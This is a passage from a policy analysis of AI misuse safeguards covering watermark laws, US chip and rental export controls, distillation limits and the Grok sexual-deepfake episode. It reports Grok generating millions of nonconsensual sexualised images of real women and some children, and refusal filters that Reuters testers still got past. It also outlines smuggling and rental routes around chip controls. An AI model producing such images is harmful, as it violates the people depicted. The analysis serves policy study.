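California puts duties on people who pass models to others. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that the system no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to cancel the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. But as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out, providers don't have to look for violations. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and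 disables its watermark is unlikely to receive a notice.

### What marking costs honest users

A watermark can also cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong. Article 50(2) exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Claude's watermark appears anyway, as Stan (2026) complains in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*. A person who asks Claude to correct the commas in an email they wrote gets back marked text. Yet a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI with no visible label, as long as an editor reviews it and takes responsibility.

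The newspaper is exempt from showing readers a label, but that doesn't excuse the AI company from putting a hidden mark in the text. The complaint about proofreading is valid, though. The software adds the watermark as the model chooses each word, whether the model is drafting an essay or making small corrections to someone else's. Anthropic could try to switch the watermark off for editing requests, but a user could then paste in a rough AI draft and ask for "corrections". The law's distinction depends on who wrote the original, which the watermarking software can't tell.

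Masnick worries that people hostile to AI will use detectors to accuse anyone who has used it at all, since a watermark doesn't show whether AI wrote an essay or only edited it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* adds that skilled users will know how to avoid the mark, so if teachers and employers treat detection as the definitive test, suspicion will fall mainly on everyone else.

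Anthropic tells users that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, not that Claude wrote it. Restricting access to the detector also keeps it away from casual accusers. This protection is incomplete, because educational organisations can apply for access, and a false accusation from a university does more damage than one from a stranger. The restriction also leaves the public without a detector. A public detector that reported only strong evidence in long texts might be a reasonable compromise, though it would miss most short posts.

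Metadata also raises a privacy concern. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name during set-up. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. When she later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name, even though she has used no AI.

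The scenario is hypothetical, but a badly chosen default setting would be enough to cause it. WITNESS also fears that governments could require journalists to attach an official identity before they publish, which the C2PA standard would allow. It still supports transparency rules in general, because a file can show that AI made it without showing who asked for it. The Code encourages companies to leave private information out of the metadata or keep it in a separate field, and California forbids verification tools from revealing personal information without consent. Neither measure stops editing software from attaching a name. Software makers could prevent this by leaving the identity field empty unless the user chooses to fill it.

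### Delays and amendments

Lawmakers changed both laws before companies had much experience complying with them, and California changed its law twice. In October 2025, the state postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports, and added the later duties for platforms and camera makers.

The EU kept its start date for new systems but gave existing ones four more months. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had spent money to meet that deadline for its existing products gained nothing over a rival that had waited. If firms learn to expect extensions, they have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

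The Code also became less demanding as its drafters revised it. The second draft called for metadata, a watermark and a central log or fingerprint, according to mvidmar. The final version requires only metadata and a watermark for most files. The law firm Freshfields says the final text also separates mandatory measures from voluntary ones and softens some of the original obligations.

California rewrote its law again on 30 September, 59 days after it took effect. This time most of the changes extended it. The new version applies to small providers as well as large ones and narrows an exemption for entertainment products to video games. It also requires hidden marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but providers no longer have to offer the option of a visible label. Companies may now use another firm's detection tool instead of building their own, which could help those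 that Indicator found without one. They may also limit access to the tool to prevent malicious use.

All these changes have so far kept the duty to mark content but altered its deadlines and details. The September rewrite shows that a legislature can repair a law quickly when it wants to. According to TechInformed, California passed it as an urgency measure, which took effect at once but needed a two-thirds majority. Few laws attract that much support, and each rewrite makes companies redo some of their work. Providers that had just built a detection tool to the original specification had to check it against the new specification within two months.

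California's duty for large platforms begins on 1 January 2027, and Indicator's audits are a baseline for measuring its effect. The EU's Article 50 puts no matching duty on platforms, so repeating the audits could distinguish California's effect from the EU's more easily than any study of the generators can.

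## The record of limits on chips, rented computing power and model access

Access limits determine who can use a technology at all, whereas a marking law changes only what an image generator produces. Refusal training acts on a request, so a refused user can reword it or try another model. Rewording doesn't get around an access limit, which applies to the person or firm making the request, but a false identity, a middleman or a stolen copy may.

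The United States has limited chip sales to China since October 2022. It introduced the limits for national security, not to keep chatbots from helping criminals. They still matter for misuse because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and criminals can download them as easily as anyone else. If the limits slow Chinese developers, they also delay when a dangerous ability becomes free to download.

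### Why chips are easier to control than models

The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that can set rules for those companies can regulate almost the whole supply. Model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone who has them can easily copy.

Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of them, as Toner pointed out, and they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes a smuggling case in which a company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts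 in total, so many of the servers were probably elsewhere.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the two countries' customs offices may also have classified the same goods differently.

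Counting chips doesn't help against someone who needs only a few. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model turned published security fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per browser version. Export rules can't realistically stop someone from renting $1,000 worth of computing power.

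A rule on chips also cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 15 days before the newest American rule took effect, so restricting Moonshot's computing power now can delay only its next model.

### Four years of changing rules

American policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
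| October 2022 | First limits on selling advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to Chinese companies' units abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Government abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Government allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on data centres that supply Chinese companies | Tighter |

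Without the 2023 change, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a foreign subsidiary. The change required sellers to get a licence for any customer that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

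The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world into tiers and controlled exports of chips and some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the new administration told officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce it. Companies were due to start complying two days later.

A reversal like this can create doubt about the rules that remain. In May 2026, the government issued guidance that licences were still required for Chinese companies' foreign units, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. By then it had also loosened the limits on one of Nvidia's better chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and require buyers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

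The limits on buying chips generally didn't cover renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to 2009. That year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, advised that its rules didn't cover supplying computing power over a network. It repeated this advice in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, usually legally.

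### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) says the new rule aims to align protections on remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an arms embargo.

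"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI since 2023, rates about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

Data centres that share work over a network count together toward the limit, so an operator can't stay under it by dividing one cluster among several buildings. A Chinese customer could perhaps still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. The customer could use them to answer users' questions or run small experiments, but they would be poorly suited to training one very large model.

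The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers. It formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The word "know" may prove to be the weak point. Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a crate of chips, because it is large and stays in one place, but its customers are easier to disguise. A Chinese company could rent through a firm with foreign owners, and the data centre's operator could say it didn't know who was really using the machines.

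### How many chips reached Chinese companies

The largest criminal case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Choudhury reports in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) that prosecutors charged three people in March with sending at least $2.5 billion of these servers to China. The accused allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over forged documents for illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

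The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes a third case, in which the owner of a technology company allegedly used false paperwork to ship more than $300 million of servers through other countries. The accusations have not led to a conviction, but the alleged methods show how someone can defeat a control that relies on counting, so an inspector who sees the right number of boxes still has to check what is inside them.

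Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, was allegedly involved in both smuggling chips and renting them out. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000, or 37 per cent, missing. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

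The total is uncertain because smuggling is done in secret. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites the smuggling estimate in the table below. The rental estimate comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on an article in the *South China Morning Post*.

| How Chinese companies got the chips | Estimated quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China, 2024–25 | More than 450,000 advanced chips | Tavenner |
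| Rental abroad, 2026 | Computing power of about 1 million H100s | ServerNews |
| Legal sales to mainland China since December 2025 | About 40,000 H200s | Grunewald |

The rows cover different periods and count different chips, so they can't be added together. Still, rental appears to have supplied more computing power than smuggling. It was mostly legal, and prosecuting every smuggler would not have reduced it. ServerNews gives a forecast of rented computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

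Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, the two routes nearly doubled what Chinese companies would otherwise have had. That is a serious but incomplete failure of the controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American companies' larger budgets must explain part of that difference.

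### Can better enforcement stop the leaks?

One proposal is to build location checks into the chips or their software so that a regulator can find out where they are. Tavenner describes growing interest in this among American policymakers. This technical fix would address the weakness of an institutional one, and could have quickly shown where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were. It would do nothing about rental, because an owner can rent out a chip without moving it from its reported location.

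Smugglers also change their methods. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace several ways restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi describes China's ability to get the chips as "sustained and adaptive". Closing one route is therefore unlikely to stop all the chips that would have passed through it, since some buyers will switch to another.

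Officials' willingness to act also matters. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. Officials also delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November, after press reports about personal ties between executives at the two companies. An audit had found the chips missing a year earlier, but the auditor was Nvidia, which had sold them.

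### Evidence that the limits slow developers down

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has the most specific evidence about a developer. People familiar with Moonshot said the company expects to take a year or longer between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

This is a forecast from unnamed people about a loss that hasn't fully happened. Moonshot might want the damage to sound large if it hopes for an exemption, or small if it hopes to reassure investors. Its dependence on foreign data centres is also uncertain. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that indicate Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes them.

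Z.AI is further behind schedule. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could push the launch into 2027, but attributed part of the existing delay to American companies' efforts to stop others from training on their models' answers.

Early signs have appeared in the rental market as well. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to approach American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's advanced B300 chip fell 7 per cent from its end-of-October level, to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with a sudden loss of Chinese customers, but a single price can fall over a few weeks for many reasons.

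Rhodium Group modelled how the computing power installed in the United States might compare, over a longer period, with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental allowed through American cloud companies | Grows slowly | 5 times |
| Rental allowed through American cloud companies | Grows quickly | 3 times |
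| Strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, no H200 sales | Grows slowly | 17 times |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, no H200 sales | Grows quickly | 5 times |

In the short run, strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in computing power over China in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. This fits Grunewald's estimate, since removing half of China's computing power would double the ratio. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the formula for time bought gives a delay of seven to eight months when a developer's supply is halved.

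The effect of strict enforcement by 2030 depends heavily on how well China's own factories do. If they do badly, enforcement more than triples the American advantage, but if they do well, it raises the advantage only from three times to five times. The controls would then still gain some time, though much less than their supporters hope.

### The lag of open-weight models as a measure of success

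If access limits work, the public should get each new capability later. The obvious measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the first date on which a closed model on public sale had matched its score. The scores come from an index meant for comparing models over time.

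| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Other measures give similar figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

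Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on a combined set of cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Companies that defend software therefore have about half a year between when a new hacking ability is first sold publicly and when it can be downloaded for free. They have somewhat longer if the developer had the ability in private first.

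But chip controls don't fully explain these delays. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, and its open-weight model was almost three times as far behind at release as Moonshot's. Meta also had unrestricted access, and its Llama model was slightly further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers of open-weight models may trail for other reasons, such as smaller budgets or a decision to keep their best work private.

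The lag also shows no steady increase under the controls, but this doesn't establish that they failed, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved with unlimited chips. They might have caught up or taken the lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons over several years are also unreliable, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, and using one set for every generation of models is misleading.

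The November rule offers a better test. If Chinese open-weight models fall further behind closed models during 2027 while American open-weight models don't, the rule would be a plausible cause, because both groups are being compared with the same closed models. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of the American companies' own restrictions, which tightened at about the same time.

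### Do controls teach China to manage without American chips?

Opponents argue that tighter limits speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, whereas sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and other prominent figures in the industry. Supporters such as Anthropic reply that the United States has only a short period in which its lead in computing power matters most, as AI begins to speed up AI research. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the companies that would use them.

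Chinese chip makers have gained customers. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that they held 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from roughly 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. These shares don't show whether Chinese companies have more computing power as a result, because banning the market leader's best products will raise local firms' share even if their output hardly grows.

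It is also unclear how much of the growth the controls caused. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing is itself trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. Beijing would probably have supported its chip makers even without the controls, though perhaps less urgently and with fewer willing customers.

A similar argument concerns efficiency, since a developer with few chips has a strong reason to use them well. In November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. Even if this is accurate, efficiency may not make up for the missing hardware, because Z.AI still wants to build the larger model it had to delay, and competitors with more chips can adopt the same methods once they are known.

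### Access to the models themselves

A developer short of chips can save computing power by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the chip controls, because Chinese developers can draw on abilities that American companies paid to create. How well the chip controls work therefore depends partly on who can open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic.

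Both companies have been trying to prevent distillation, and a source told The Business Times that their measures are part of why Z.AI's model is late. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the American government and American competitors. The delay is evidence that limits on model access can work against a well-funded company, although that evidence comes from one unnamed person and the measures include software as well as account rules.

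Distillation is an unusually favourable case for limits on model access because it requires a great many answers. Suppose a developer needs 10 million answers and each account supplies 2,000 before the host bans it, so the developer must open 5,000 accounts. If an identity check raises the cost of a false account from $1 to $50, the total cost rises from $5,000 to $250,000, and the host has 5,000 chances to notice a pattern. The same check is a much weaker barrier to someone who wants 20 answers about a poison, because they need only one account and pay $50.

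Like chip controls, account bans and identity checks are thus a real obstacle to anyone who needs large amounts of computing power or model access, but only a small one to anyone who needs little. This is a reason to keep a model's refusals in place even for customers who have passed an identity check.

Gated access is more demanding than a ban, and a company can go further by withholding its strongest model from the public. How long either measure helps depends on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears. If one becomes free to download six or seven months later, gating a model's hacking abilities protects the public for about that long, unless open-weight developers hold theirs back, as Moonshot partly did.

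### Who gets in, and who gets shut out

Identity checks fail when the applicant is a real company with a false purpose. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office seemed vacant and whose owners had links to a fund already on the department's blacklist. In another example from the chip trade, Megaspeed quickly became one of Nvidia's official cloud partners.

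Grunewald finds that in the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company typically orders far more chips than its business seems to need and gets them anyway. The DNA suppliers in Esvelt's covert test made the same mistake when they shipped to a customer with no laboratory. For a check to be useful, the seller has to ask what the customer will do with the product, and it loses the sale if the answer is unsatisfactory.

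Limits can also make the reverse error and shut out legitimate users. The clearest case from 2026 is the suspension of Claude Fable 5, when Americans lost access because of an American order aimed at foreign nationals. A company that had verified every user's nationality could have followed the order more precisely, but it would still have shut out foreign security researchers and ordinary foreign customers, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

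The order immediately removed the risk from the hosted model but placed a heavy burden on users. The new classifier, a technical fix, then restored access with a much lighter burden on them. This is an unusually clear example of how the two kinds of fix can work in sequence.

A government can't suspend an open-weight model in the same way. It can only forbid people to host, sell or use it. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A ban would have led law-abiding companies to stop using the models, but criminals could have kept their copies.

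### Refusals and access limits on the four tests

| Test | Refusals and classifiers | Limits on chips and rented power | Gated access to hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | From very low to high, depending on the company | High only against those who need many chips | High only against those who need many answers |
| Coverage | Hosted models whose owners make the effort | Most of the world's advanced chips, but no published model | Only hosts that check their customers |
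| Durability | Good while the company keeps improving them | Poor, since policy reverses and training gets cheaper | Until a comparable model is free to download |
| Repair | Less than three weeks for Fable 5 | Four years for the rental gap | Immediate for one account, slow for a false company |

Gaps in a model's refusals can be fixed much faster than gaps in chip limits. The government limited chip sales to China in October 2022 but did not limit rental of the same chips until November 2026, and it gave existing suppliers another 90 days. It had known about remote computing since at least 2009. Over the same period, a company that left a known jailbreak open would still have replaced the model several times.

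Which safeguard is harder to get around depends on the attacker. Well-maintained refusals are the better protection against an individual customer who intends harm, because that person needs only a few answers and can get past an identity check at little expense. Against a developer that intends to train its own model, an American company's refusals help only where they interfere with distillation. The main obstacles for that developer are limits on chips and rented computing power, even though smuggling and rental have roughly halved the effect of those limits.

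Neither fix does much to stop someone who has a capable open-weight model and $1,000. Chip limits can delay the release of such models, but only by slowing the developers who publish them.

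## Image filters and criminal law against sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual deepfake costs far less than $1,000 and takes hardly any skill. Since 2023, anyone with an internet connection and one photograph of a person has been able to make a fake nude of them, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The harm is making or sharing sexual images of real people without their consent, and many of the victims are children. A survey for UNICEF, cited in Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), estimated that 1.2 million children had been targeted in 11 countries.

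In January 2026, regulators threatened a company over sexual deepfakes and the company added filters, within about two weeks. The short timespan makes it easier than usual to see how the institutional and technical fixes affected each other.

### Filters, offences and takedown duties

A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, or filter requests and generated images. A platform can store a fingerprint of each image that a victim reports and block later uploads that match. Matching can't stop a new fake, because nobody has reported it yet.

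None of this software can detect consent, so a developer has to refuse the whole class of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this trade-off worthwhile for nudes.

On the institutional side, a legislature can make it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes, require platforms to remove them on request, or ban "nudify" services, websites and apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Officials and campaigners can also press app stores, payment firms and advertising networks to stop doing business with those services.

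### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter someone's photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. xAI launched this editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

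Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million (41 per cent) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

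Both estimates count sexualised images, including images of people in swimwear or underwear, and some of the people shown may have consented or may not be real. But the estimates exclude everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

| Date | What the company did | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Launched image editing | |
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X; a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal |
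| 8 January | Limited image creation on X to paying users | |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | Announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | California had begun investigating and several countries had blocked Grok |
| 26 January | | European Commission opened an investigation |
| 26 March | | Amsterdam court banned the practice |
| 14 October | | Ofcom narrowed its investigation, which remained open |

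The technology to prevent this already existed. After the January changes, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised versions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, they then gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused every time. Missing context usually makes such requests hard to judge, but the reporters often told Grok that the person hadn't consented.

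xAI had little commercial reason to copy its rivals. X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, though without mentioning the images. Musk at first defended users' right to generate whatever was legal, and the company changed the software only under threat of regional bans, by Social Media Today's account. The order of events fits that explanation, but public anger was growing at the same time and could have had some of the same effect.

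X's description of its own restrictions is the best evidence that the law mattered. According to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), X promised to "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where this was illegal. The company could evidently build the filter, and it chose where to use it based on each country's law.

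### Whether the new filters worked

Conger and colleagues found that limiting the feature to paying users significantly cut the number of public images, and that after 14 January the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis. But it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's app or website.

The filters were weak elsewhere. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in the first Reuters test, between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in the second, on 27 and 28 January. With so few prompts, the improvement could be chance. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, and some of its other failures to comply were just error messages. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok would readily undress men for free, and on the website without an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe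 stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

Problems continued for months. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire* (NewsX) describes a later NBC News review that found new sexualised images and short videos of real women on X. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content.

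Regulatory pressure got a filter installed in days but didn't ensure that it worked. Checking whether it works requires repeated tests by someone other than the company. Ofcom ran its own audit of Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, but hadn't published a finding on illegal images by mid-October.

### Britain and the Netherlands

British law had a gap where the filters were weakest. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones.

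A separate criminal law applies to the user. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already an offence in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one or ask someone else to create one. The new law covers images that never leave a person's computer, though the police will rarely find out about those.

Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Nine months into the case, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still gave no date for a decision. During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts with no age check could see pornography on X. X fixed this separate problem as soon as Ofcom raised it.

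The Dutch courts were faster. Offlimits, a non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, asked for an urgent order in February and won it on 26 March. xAI argued that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be penalized for what malicious users did. But Offlimits had demonstrated in court on 9 March that Grok could still undress people in images, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026).

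Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the court ruled against X and xAI because they had failed to show that their safeguards were effective. This removes the usual obstacle to enforcement, since a company that has to prove its filter works gains nothing by withholding information about it. The court also barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce sexual deepfakes, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of noncompliance, up to €10 million, or 100 days.

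The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. The later reports of abuse suggest that xAI either disagreed or couldn't comply.

### The Take It Down Act

The main American law, the Take It Down Act, has two parts. The first has made it a federal crime since 19 May 2025 to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether they are real or AI-made (IAPP, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The second took effect a year later and requires platforms to give people a way to request removal. A platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the consumer protection agency, enforces these rules, and the penalty is $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images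 Online*, 2026).

The FTC began enforcement by sending warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported on 20 May. It also opened a website for complaints, and in September it published instructions for victims whose requests a platform had ignored for more than 48 hours. These actions are not evidence that images come down faster. A better measure would be the share of valid requests that platforms meet on time, which the FTC could estimate by sampling the numbered records it encourages platforms to keep.

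The Act would have done little against the Grok images. Reuters noted that its reporters neither requested nor received full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under the law. Most bikini pictures are therefore probably outside it. Victims also have to find and report each image that does qualify. By Conger and colleagues' lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or 400,000 in the two days a platform has to answer one request. A filter on the generator is much better suited to that volume.

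Takedown duties can also lead platforms to remove lawful images, such as news photographs or consensual pornography that someone reports falsely. Suppose a platform loses $1 by wrongly removing a lawful post, and regulators penalise one in a hundred failures to remove an unlawful one. The expected penalty for leaving up an unlawful image is about $531, so the platform is better off deleting anything with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being unlawful. A platform that cares about its users' trust will count a wrongful removal as a larger loss, but a short deadline and a large penalty only for failing to remove unlawful images still encourage it to delete first and investigate later.

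### Nudify services before and after lawsuits

Dedicated nudify sites have no reputation to protect, so they are a harder test for the law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that people visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year.

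The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that by June 2025, 10 sites had closed and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business permanently. Eight months later, Chiu told Mantzarlis that the number of closed sites was 11, "at least in California". Two defendants had settled, Chiu expected to win against at least three others by default, and the office was still trying to deliver court papers to another.

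The closures don't seem to have reduced demand for the leading sites. Indicator found that ten top nudifiers received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Some of those visitors may have come from the closed sites. Total traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but nobody has a comparison group to test this.

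The companies that nudifiers rely on are easier to reach than the operators. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram in a little over two months, and more than 25,000 over the year. Six of the ten leading sites let visitors log in with a Google account, and five used services from Cloudflare, a company that helps websites stay online. These firms have known addresses and legal departments, and they can drop a customer without identifying its owner. A nudifier can look for replacements, but it would probably lose casual users in the meantime.

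An outright ban would give these companies a clearer duty, but legislators have to define what they are banning. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who condemns the apps, thinks the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional, and that it lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. The EU has added a ban on nudifier apps to its AI Act. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the ban would apply from December 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

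### Why labels and watermarks don't help

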